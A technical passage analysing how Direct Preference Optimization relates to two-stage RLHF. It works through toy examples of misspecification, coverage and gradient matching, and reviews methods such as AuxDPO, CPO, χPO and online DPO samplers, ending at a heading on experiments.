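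Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 gives 1, 2 and 0, the rewards of B, C and A in the toy case, so the same letters can stand for them. This time the reference gives each response a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter θ. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to

1, e^θ and e^(−θ).

At θ = 0 the policy equals the reference. The policy can make C more probable only by making B less probable. Its margins are βθ for B over A, −βθ for C over A and −2βθ for C over B, while the true reward gaps are 1, 2 and 1. The preference for B over A requires a positive θ and the other two require a negative one, so no value fits all three. The table gives the policy at the minimum of the DPO loss for β = 1.

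| Comparisons of B–A, C–A and C–B | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.314 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 1.17 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 0.316 | 0.472 | 0.212 | 0.90 |
| Almost all B–A | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.245 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 1.42 |

DPO improves the policy when all pairs are equally common. But if comparisons of B with A dominate, DPO raises the probability of B to fit them, which also lowers the probability of C because the policy has only one parameter. C, the best response, becomes the least probable of the three, and the expected reward falls below that of the untrained policy. This happens once B–A comparisons are more than about 3.65 times as common as each of the others, an imbalance that a real dataset could easily contain.

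In this example, the better response loses probability and a worse one gains it, whereas likelihood displacement lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, usually the rejected one's more. The usual explanations for DPO's failures do not apply either, because the labels are unlimited and follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the optimisation is exact, and, as Gopalan and colleagues point out, the reference gives every response a substantial probability.

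### Why two-stage RLHF escapes

RLHF fits the reward before it restricts the policy. An ordinary reward model for this prompt has three free parameters, so with unlimited labels it recovers the true rewards however the labels are divided among the pairs. The second stage then searches the one-parameter family for the policy with the highest KL-penalised reward. The reference policy belongs to that family and has no KL penalty, so the selected policy must have at least as high an expected reward as the reference. RLHF therefore cannot make the policy worse in the way that DPO does.

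The advantage depends on the reward model being less restricted than the policy. If the reward model could produce only rewards of the form 0, a and −a for A, B and C, it would fit the same a as DPO, and reinforcement learning would reach the same policy.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out the general pattern assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score each policy by the KL-penalised objective under the true reward.

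| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | DPO and RLHF are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; equal if both have matching limits |

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is weaker than the policy, because RLHF then loses information in the reward model that the policy could have used. This is a realistic case, and Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT's small reward model as an example.

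They also considered online DPO, which gathers new comparisons of responses sampled from the current policy during training. When the policy is limited but the reward model is not, online DPO does not always perform as well as RLHF, even with a sampling scheme that makes the DPO loss approximate the KL-penalised objective. When the policy and the reward model have matching limits, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

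RLHF can also have an advantage when both models are flexible enough but data are limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model fitted to use only a few features has an error of order (k log d)/n after n comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because turning the reward into a policy hides this simple structure. With ten relevant features out of a thousand, k log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. The task was designed to show this difference, so the result does not establish how often real rewards are this simple.

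*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that misspecification of size γ lowers DPO's performance by an amount at least proportional to γ, and RLHF's by an amount at most proportional to γ². When the reward model has too little capacity, both methods lose performance at comparable rates. But the γ² rate follows almost directly from the theorem's assumption that some available reward function lies within a multiple of γ² of the true one, so the result restates the benefit of a good reward model more than it explains it.

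### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives the loss extra variables to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Each training response gets an auxiliary number δ, and the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(m + δ_w − δ_l).

Without a constraint, the values δ(y) alone could fit all the labels, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises the squared length of the average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y|x) over the training responses. This restricts δ to reward changes that would not alter the RLHF policy, at least when that policy is close to the reference.

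In the three-response example, a small change in θ shifts probability between B and C and leaves A almost unchanged. Near the reference, the RLHF solution therefore depends only on the difference between the rewards of B and C, so adding the same amount to both has no effect. AuxDPO can set δ to 1.5 for B and C and to 0 for A. With βθ = −0.5, the policy's implicit rewards add −0.5 for B and 0.5 for C. The totals are 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, so every predicted preference is correct and the pair counts no longer affect the result.

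The resulting policy is close to RLHF's only when β is large. In the example, βθ at the exact RLHF optimum is −0.53 when β = 10, close to −0.5, but −0.995 when β = 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF optimum for sufficiently large β. Developers usually set β to 0.1 or lower, so the proof guarantees little about ordinary training runs.

In their experiments, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data. Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller after training on MMLU-Pro itself, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, where the theory predicts that misspecification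 should be worst.

It is less clear why AuxDPO helped when all the weights were trainable. A large language model has far more parameters than a preference dataset has responses, so the gradients of the training responses are probably linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, and the policy can match any small change in the rewards of those responses without δ. Gopalan and colleagues' implementation applies the constraint batch by batch and includes a mechanism to stop δ from shrinking to zero. The auxiliary variables may therefore help in another way, perhaps by absorbing some label noise.

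Even a large network can behave like a restricted policy if its training is constrained. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* counts early stopping and weight decay as constraints, and proves that under such constraints the change of variables from reward to policy no longer strictly holds. An earlier workshop paper, *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, reached the same conclusion and derived the DPO loss from a Gaussian estimation problem instead. A new derivation can justify the loss on other grounds but does not restore its link to the RLHF optimum.

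### Must the optimum prefer the chosen response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence needs another condition. (They are not the group that developed DPO-Shift.) In their view, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than its rejected partner. From the formula for π*, this requires

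log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

The condition fails when the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one and β is large. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO then optimises for improvement relative to the reference rather than for agreement with human preferences, as RLHF does.

For the toy prompt with its original reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the RLHF-optimal policy at β = 2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.439, 0.362 and 0.199. This order is the reverse of people's preferences, so the condition fails for all three pairs. DPO treats the same policy as follows.

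| Pair | Probabilities under the optimum | DPO margin | Predicted preference | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.362 and 0.439 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| C over B | 0.199 and 0.362 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| C over A | 0.199 and 0.439 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

Every prediction matches the labels, so no other policy has a lower expected DPO loss. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even though the condition fails for every pair.

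The proof mistakenly counts labels in only one direction. Yang and colleagues take a pair for which the condition fails, raise the odds of the chosen response slightly above those in π*, and show that the loss on that label falls. But in the toy case, 12% of labellers prefer A to C, and the loss on their labels rises. At π*, the two effects cancel exactly, because the majority contributes 0.881 × 0.119 and the minority 0.119 × 0.881. This step also never uses the failure of the condition, so if it were valid, it would equally show that π* is not DPO's optimum when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. Elsewhere in the appendix, the paper gives the same formula for DPO's optimum as for RLHF's, without requiring the condition.

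Yang and colleagues reply to part of this objection in the paper. They accept that substituting π* into the Bradley–Terry model is valid whichever response π* prefers, but say the condition concerns whether the objectives are equivalent. They argue that the DPO loss on a labelled pair always falls as the chosen response's odds rise, so its optimum is at infinity, while RLHF's optimum is finite and may favour the rejected response. This is true if each pair has one label or unanimous labels. But in that case DPO's optimum, like a reward model's, is at infinity even when π* strongly prefers the chosen response, so the condition makes no difference.

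### An objection to the shared objective

The optimum that Yang and colleagues criticise at β = 2 therefore results from the KL-penalised objective. They acknowledge in their appendix that RLHF also favours the rejected response in this situation, and they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. They argue that RLHF makes this trade-off explicitly while DPO implicitly optimises something else, but the toy case shows that DPO makes the same trade-off.

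One could reasonably want a policy that always gives preferred responses more probability, which *New Desiderata* calls BT-optimal and treats as a separate goal. It proves that DPO, IPO and a broad family of related losses cannot improve the policy on some prompts without changing it on others where the reference is already BT-optimal. For the toy prompt, lowering β is enough to put the responses in the right order. B overtakes A when β falls below 1.44, C overtakes A below 1.12, and C overtakes B below 0.91.

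For long responses, however, ranking by raw probability is an odd goal. Yang and colleagues found that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference model's log-odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the average reward gap divided by β was 0.20. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in length. A good answer that is 50 tokens longer than a bad one will often be less probable under any sensible policy.

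The 45.5% failure rate also depends on the scale of the rewards. A value of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means an average reward gap of 0.02, at which people would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The scores are therefore probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Rescaling them would lower the failure rate, but even a gap of 1 would add only 10 nats, which is small compared with 46.7.

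### Does the gradient vanish?

Yang and colleagues also argue that policies get stuck because DPO's gradient is small when the reference gives the chosen response a much lower probability than the rejected one, and shrinks further as the policy comes closer to making the two equally probable. They are wrong about the start of training, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however unlikely its chosen response.

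The gradient weight does fall as the margin grows. If the reference makes the chosen response less probable than the rejected one by 46.7 nats, then at β = 0.1 the margin must reach 4.67 before the two are equally probable, and the weight there is only 0.009. But at that margin the policy already predicts that 99% of people prefer the chosen response. If fewer do, the dissenting labels make training settle at a smaller margin, where the policy is π*. In the toy case at β = 2, making C as probable as A would require a margin of 3.58 and a predicted preference of 97%, but only 88% of people prefer C. With unanimous labels, the margin keeps growing, but the last part of the increase needed for equal probability can take longer than a normal training run.

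### Constrained Preference Optimization

To make policies prefer the chosen responses, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen response than for the rejected one. After an approximation, this leads to a loss called Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO):

−log σ(m − γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is DPO with an offset that grows when the reference gives either response a low probability. Under their formula, γ must be at least 0.136 to order all three toy pairs correctly at β = 2.

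That guarantee treats each pair separately. CPO raises the target margin by 11.7γ for C over A, 13.3γ for C over B and 5γ for B over A. But a policy's margins are differences between rewards, so the margin for C over A must equal the sum of the other two, a requirement that cyclic preferences also violate. The increases for C over B and B over A add up to 18.3γ rather than 11.7γ, so no policy can reach all three targets.

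A 100-token response at one nat per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. If the formula used such probabilities directly, the offset would be so large that every pair would keep a weight of 1 throughout training. A working implementation presumably rescales the probabilities.

CPO did better than DPO in the experiments. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, with 90% intervals of about ±2 points.

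Yang and colleagues then deliberately made the reference worse by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from part of the dataset. They trained with this reference on the rest of the pairs. The last two columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
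| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

DPO performs poorly with a poor reference model, and CPO's offset clearly helps. But Yang and colleagues did not run RLHF from the same reference models. RLHF's KL penalty would have kept the policy close to the same poor reference, so the experiment cannot establish that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives.

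In another comparison, they ran DPO with the reference's log-odds clipped at zero, so that the reference never appeared to favour a rejected response. If negative log-odds were the main problem, clipping should have fixed most of it, but this version had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. CPO's gains therefore probably come mainly from larger target margins, which keep the gradient strong for longer, as the offsets in SimPO and similar methods do.

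## How DPO's updates differ from those of reinforcement learning

DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning can share an optimum and still take different steps towards it. Reinforcement learning updates the policy on responses the policy has just generated, while DPO uses the pairs in its dataset. If the policy itself generated those pairs, the two updates can be nearly proportional. Otherwise, DPO has no direct control over responses missing from the dataset.

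### The policy gradient and the DPO gradient

Reinforcement learning climbs the gradient of the KL-penalised objective J(π), known as the policy gradient:

∇J = E[(r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) ∇log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π.

In reinforcement learning, the policy samples a response, whose score is its reward minus β times its log-ratio. The update follows the gradient of the response's log-probability, multiplied by that score. Differentiating the log-ratio adds a term −β E[∇log π(y|x)], which is zero because probabilities sum to one. For the same reason, subtracting a constant from every score leaves the average update unchanged, so the update raises a response's log-probability only if the response scores above average. PPO follows an estimate of this gradient, and its value function estimates the average score.

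DPO moves in the direction

−∇L = β E[σ(−m)(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))], with pairs from the dataset.

In DPO's update, the reward enters only through the labels, and the log-ratios enter only through the weight σ(−m). DPO never computes the KL term. KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over the policy's own responses, so measuring or reducing it requires samples from the current policy, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out. DPO constrains only the differences between log-ratios of responses in the data.

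The two policies in the section on likelihood displacement fit a single preference for C over B equally well. At β = 1, the KL-penalised objective is 0.57 for the first policy and −0.24 for the second, compared with 0.50 for the reference. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would therefore move away from the second policy.

### When the policy writes the pairs

Suppose that at each step the current policy writes two independent responses, y1 and y2, and a labeller compares them. Let Δr be the true reward gap r(x, y1) − r(x, y2), and let m be the margin of y1 over y2. Under Bradley–Terry, the labeller prefers y1 with probability σ(Δr). As in the calculation of the equilibrium margin, the average push on m is this probability minus the policy's prediction, σ(Δr) − σ(m), which gives

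∇L = −β E[(σ(Δr) − σ(m))(∇log π(y1|x) − ∇log π(y2|x))].

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, use this form of the gradient. Swapping y1 and y2 changes nothing, so the two terms in the last bracket contribute equally:

∇L = −2β E[(σ(Δr) − σ(m)) ∇log π(y1|x)].

Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so σ(Δr) − σ(m) is approximately (Δr − m)/4. The difference Δr − m is the score of y1 in the policy gradient, r − β log(π/π_ref), minus the score of y2. Since y2 is independent of y1, its score acts as a constant and drops out of the average. That leaves

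∇L ≈ −(β/2) ∇J.

When the policy generates the responses and the reward gaps and margins are small, a descent step on the DPO loss is a policy-gradient step scaled by β/2. The second response serves as a baseline for the first, as the value function does in PPO. The update also includes the KL penalty, because the log-ratios are computed on the policy's own responses.

The table shows the first update in the toy case at β = 1, where each response has its own adjustable score and the policy starts equal to the reference.

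| Update to the scores of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the policy gradient | −0.150 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| DPO, pairs from the current policy | −0.129 | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| The same, but the better response always wins | −0.240 | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| DPO, each of the three pairs equally common | −0.204 | 0 | 0.204 |

The first two rows are close. C gains a little less under DPO because the sigmoid compresses its lead over A to σ(2) − σ(0) = 0.38, where the straight line would give 0.5. In the last row, how often each pair appears depends on the dataset, and B gets no push because its wins over A cancel its losses to C. With unlimited labels, that row still leads to the same optimum, but the updates along the way are different.

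The third row describes a common situation. Huang and colleagues, in their work on selecting preference pairs by reward margin, note that a reward model often supplies the labels and always marks the higher-scoring response as preferred. With such labels, sampling from the current policy does not restore the link with the policy gradient, because the derivation depends on labels that sometimes favour the worse response.

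The linear approximation also requires Δr and m to be small individually. If the true gap Δr is 6 and the margin m has reached 3, the approximation gives a push of 0.75, but the actual push is σ(6) − σ(3), or 0.045, about a seventeenth as much. DPO therefore corrects such a pair slowly, even though at β = 0.1 the missing 3 units correspond to a factor of e³⁰ in the odds. The policy gradient has no sigmoid and does not slow down in this way. But the reward model in RLHF was trained with the same loss, so the slow correction may have happened at that earlier stage.

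### A squared loss makes the match exact

The mismatch disappears if the loss is the squared difference (Δr − m)². For pairs from the current policy, its gradient is

−2β E[(Δr − m)(∇log π(y1|x) − ∇log π(y2|x))] = −4β ∇J.

This holds for margins of any size because it doesn't require approximating a sigmoid. The only condition is that we treat the sampled pairs as fixed when differentiating, even though they depend on the policy.

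Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, place a loss of this type between reinforcement learning and DPO. They order methods by how much each must know about the reward. The most demanding fit the policy to a target distribution, the next match rewards, then reward differences, and DPO needs only to know which response won. (They also state that DPO's target is not the KL-regularised optimum, which conflicts with the earlier proof.)

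The squared loss above needs numerical rewards, which requires training a reward model. Calandriello and colleagues show that a squared loss can also work with labels alone. They run IPO on pairs from the current policy and prove that its expected gradient matches that of self-play, in which the policy maximises its win rate against a copy of itself minus a KL penalty. The match is exact because IPO's gradient is linear in the label, so random disagreement among labellers averages out to the true win rate. However, this objective uses win rates in place of rewards. Online DPO keeps the original objective, and Calandriello and colleagues show that, under Bradley–Terry, online DPO's gradient is zero at the RLHF solution.

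### Responses that the data leave out

DPO does not directly raise or lower the probability of a response that appears in no pair. Pan and colleagues state as a theorem that a gradient step leaves this probability unchanged, so DPO cannot promote a good response that is missing from the data. Their warning is sensible, but the theorem is too strong, because the probability can still change in two ways.

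The first is normalisation. Suppose the toy dataset compares only B and C, with unlimited labels, and each response has its own score. At β = 1, training raises C's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, which gives the correct margin of 1. The new probabilities of A, B and C are 0.634, 0.192 and 0.174. A is the worst response and its score has not changed, but its probability has risen because B lost more probability than C gained.

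The second way is through shared parameters, which can help a great deal. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, each described by two features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The policy has one weight per feature. If the responses are A, B and C with their usual rewards, and the data contain only comparisons of A with B, then DPO at β = 1 lowers the first weight by 1 and raises the second by 1. The probabilities become 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which is the KL-regularised optimum for an even reference. The best response, C, is now the most probable even though it never appeared in the data, while the probability of the chosen response, B, has fallen from 1/3 to 0.245.

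That works because the rewards happen to rise linearly with the features. If C were the worst response, the same data would produce the same policy. A separate reward model does not solve this problem, since it learns from the same comparisons and its reward for C is also a guess. Reinforcement learning, however, samples C once the policy starts to produce it, and penalises the policy for C's log-ratio.

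### Coverage

Shi and colleagues prove an inequality that shows where errors matter. For any policy π,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ E[Δr − m], with y1 sampled from π* and y2 from π.

A policy does nearly as well as the optimal policy if its margins are accurate on pairs made up of one response from the optimal policy and one from the policy itself. DPO makes margins accurate on the pairs in the dataset, which may be quite different, and coverage measures how different they are.

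Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy generates the response pairs and that the learned rewards have a mean squared error of ε on that policy's responses. If no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference does, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C√ε. The same form of bound holds for RLHF with a smaller C, because the limit C only has to hold for policies close to the reference.

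The smaller C follows from a bound on the KL divergence between the RLHF policy and the reference. The RLHF policy maximises the penalised objective, so it does at least as well on it as the reference, whose KL penalty is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the policy can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference. Its penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) therefore cannot exceed 2R, and the KL divergence is at most 2R/β.

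DPO has no such limit, as their counterexample shows. The reference policy gives positive probability to y1 and y2 and none to y3. If the implicit rewards of y1 and y2 are both 0.01 lower than under the optimal policy, their difference is still right, so the DPO loss is still at its minimum. At β = 0.1, however, both probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−0.1), and the missing 9.5% has to go to y3. Because the reference gives y3 no probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J(π) is −∞.

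The KL divergence is infinite only because the reference gives y3 a probability of zero. If the reference were a real language model and gave y3 a probability of 10⁻⁴³, y3 would add about 9 nats to the divergence. At β = 0.1 that is a penalty of 0.9, still a large loss from an error of 0.01. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give y3 an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable bounds DPO's implicit rewards.

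RLHF's limit is fairly loose, though. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20 nats, which is enough for a policy to give all its probability to a response that the reference model produces once in 485 million samples.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak offline

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the data are fixed, the KL divergence does not measure the real danger, which is that the policy moves to responses whose rewards the data hardly determine. It argues that the penalty should grow with the uncertainty about those rewards.

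Let e(y) be the error in the learned reward of response y. Training controls the average of e² over the reference's responses, but the policy suffers the errors on its own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| ≤ √(C_π × E_ref[e²]), where C_π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

C_π is the policy's coverage coefficient. It equals 1 for the reference and is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the reference, up to a constant shift and scaling. If a policy always gives one response, and the reference gives that response with probability 1 in 1,000, then C_π = 1,000 and the policy's reward errors could be about 32 times as large as the reference's. Its KL divergence is only 6.9 nats, a penalty of 0.69 at β = 0.1. For policies like this one, the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of C_π, while the potential error grows with its square root.

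Their alternative, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO has the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref, χPO has

φ(z) = z + log z.

The new term z corresponds to a χ² penalty. The logarithm stays because the derivation requires a policy that never reduces a response's probability to zero, which a χ² penalty alone would not ensure. Since φ(z) grows almost in proportion to z when z is large, a given reward gap produces a much smaller increase in probability than under the KL penalty alone. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as probable as the reference does, up to a constant factor. The corresponding limit under the KL penalty alone is e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 11 and 22,026.

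Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n preference pairs. A safe response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have a reference probability of 1/(2n) each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. The learner knows everything except which rare response has the reward of 1. With n = 10, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner has to guess. The table shows the result of a wrong guess at β = 0.1.

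| Policy, n = 10 | Safe response | Bad rare response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

RLHF with the same wrong reward and a KL penalty would produce the same results as the DPO row, so this weakness comes from the objective the two methods share. A larger β would also prevent DPO's failure here. At β = 1/log n, the probability of the bad response shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no value of β works for DPO in some problems.

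Their guarantee for χPO compares it with any policy π′ one cares to name. With a suitable β, the expected reward of χPO falls short of that of π′ by at most an amount of order

V e^(2R) √(C_π′ log(N/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of policies in the class and V bounds the differences between implicit rewards. Only the coverage of π′ matters. If the reference covers some good policy well, χPO does nearly as well as that policy, however poorly the reference covers everything else. DPO's corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

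The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, response pairs sampled from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains the optimum under the mixed penalty. Choosing the best β requires knowing C_π′; otherwise the bound grows with C_π′ instead of its square root. The factor e^(2R) is about 55 for the toy rewards. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model itself, because labels provide little information about the size of a reward gap when nearly everyone agrees. They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO, a popular remedy for likelihood displacement, does not give this kind of guarantee unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

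### Online and iterative DPO

Collecting new pairs during training directly addresses the coverage problem. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses after each pass through the data, labellers compare them, and training continues on the new pairs. Online DPO does this after every step. Both methods use DPO's loss and need no value function.

New pairs sampled from the current policy correct the kind of drift that a fixed dataset allows. When the toy data contained only B and C, A's probability rose to 0.634. If that policy generated the next batch of pairs, 46% would compare A with one of the other responses, and A would lose most of those comparisons. However, an excellent response with a tiny probability may still go undiscovered, because the policy may never generate it.

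The main difficulty with online DPO is labelling new responses. People cannot easily judge them after every training step, so a reward model or another language model usually does it. Online DPO then needs a separate judge, which DPO was meant to avoid.

Song and colleagues propose a less demanding compromise, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It trains on the fixed preference pairs with DPO's loss and adds a penalty for KL(π‖π_ref), which it estimates from unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy. In a summarisation experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the KL divergence from the reference was 69 nats after DPO and 49 after HyPO, and HyPO's summaries also won more often, so a good deal of the drift under DPO's implicit constraint was avoidable. Because HyPO's samples are unlabelled, they can be used only to measure how far the policy has moved, not to correct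 a mistaken reward.

### Which pairs to sample

Drawing both responses from the current policy may not be the best choice. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) show in *PILAF* that it misaligns the DPO gradient with the policy gradient, because the sigmoid shrinks the contribution of pairs with large margins. They propose sampling those pairs more often to correct this.

For a pair with margin m, the slope of the sigmoid is 1/(2 + e^m + e^(−m)). The scheme is therefore designed to sample each pair 2 + e^m + e^(−m) times as often as plain sampling would, up to a constant. It sometimes draws both responses from π, and otherwise draws one from a policy proportional to π exp(r̂) and the other from one proportional to π exp(−r̂), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The first policy exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the second partly undoes them. With an extra weight for each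 prompt, the oversampling cancels the slope of the sigmoid, and the DPO gradient is proportional to the policy gradient up to a second-order error.

This is a better approximation than the one for plain sampling. It requires the margin to be close to the true reward gap, but both can be large. It has little advantage early in training, because every margin starts near zero and the three sampling distributions are almost the same.

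Shi and colleagues had already arrived at a similar mixture by studying how quickly the margins reach the reward gaps. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a separate score for every response and exact gradients. With uniform sampling, where every pair is equally likely, the largest error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. They also prove that, near the optimum, uniform sampling can shrink the error by at most a roughly constant factor per step. With the mixture, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1), so the exponent roughly doubles at every step. After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 with uniform sampling and 0.0000002 with the mixture.

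The mixture is so much faster because it makes the update almost linear in the error. A suitable step size can then remove the linear part at once, leaving only a remainder proportional to the error squared. Real training has noisy gradients, for which Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls at a linear rate to the level of the noise. The advantage over uniform sampling is therefore likely to be much smaller in practice.

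Their experiments are consistent with that expectation. After three rounds of iterative DPO on the Safe-RLHF dataset, the mixed sampler beat the reference model on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for plain sampling from the current policy. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Feng and colleagues report a larger benefit with Llama-3.1-8B. Their sampler matched other schemes in iterative DPO with over 40% less labelling and computation. In both studies, a reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so neither measured how people would rate the trained models.

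### Tokens as actions

The comparison so far treats a whole response as one action, but PPO's value function estimates how well a partial response is likely to turn out. DPO has no separate value network, but Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that its policy implicitly contains a value function.

Take the prompt and the tokens so far as the state s, and the next token as the action a. For an optimal policy under the KL penalty, the probability of a token is

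π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

Q(s, a) is the best achievable total of future reward minus KL penalty after choosing a, and V(s) is the corresponding value before the choice. A language model's softmax has the same form, so its raw scores for tokens, multiplied by β, can serve as Q for some reward function. If s′ is the state after adding token a, then

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

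The log-ratio of a token thus measures how much that token improves or worsens the expected outcome, which is known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. Summing these equations over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus V at the prompt. V at the prompt is the β log Z(x) of the original derivation, so the DPO loss is unchanged.

For example, suppose A and B both start with the token "Well", C starts with "Yes", and the second token determines the rest. At β = 1, the optimal policy has these log-ratios.

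| Choice | Reference | Optimal policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Well" as first token | 0.900 | 0.657 | −0.31 |
| "Yes" as first token | 0.100 | 0.343 | 1.23 |
| A after "Well" | 0.667 | 0.424 | −0.45 |
| B after "Well" | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.55 |

Although people reward only complete responses, "Well" has a negative log-ratio because it rules out C, which lowers the value from 0.77 at the prompt to 0.45. The two log-ratios for A add up to −0.77, the implicit reward of the whole response.

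The token-level reading does not change the optimal policy, because a distribution over whole responses fixes the probability of every next token. It also extends the theory to tasks that give rewards before the response is complete. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any such reward function up to a shift that leaves preferences over complete responses unchanged. Because of that shift, the labels cannot show whether people disliked a particular token or what usually follows it.

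Rafailov and colleagues also present a qualitative example as an early sign that DPO can learn which part of a response is at fault. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two mistakes, a salary of 250k and a "management position". The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at the incorrect tokens.

A single DPO update does not distinguish a response's correct tokens from its mistaken ones. The gradient of log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens, and DPO multiplies the whole sum by the same coefficient, βσ(−m), so it pushes down both kinds of token in a rejected response with equal weight. PPO can give each token in a response its own advantage estimate. DPO has to rely on many pairs, in which harmless tokens appear about equally often in chosen and rejected responses, so the updates to them roughly cancel.

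If a DPO policy's log-ratios already include the value of what comes next, searching for its most probable response amounts to searching for high reward with a value function as a guide. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. On 256 Reddit posts, using five beams raised the win rate of DPO-trained summarisers by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

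## Experiments comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning can reach the same policy, but no real training run reaches it exactly, so experiments are needed to show which produces the better model. The first experiments, in 2023, favoured DPO. Most comparisons since then have favoured reinforcement learning, though much of its advantage disappears when DPO also trains on fresh responses from the model.

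### The 2023 results

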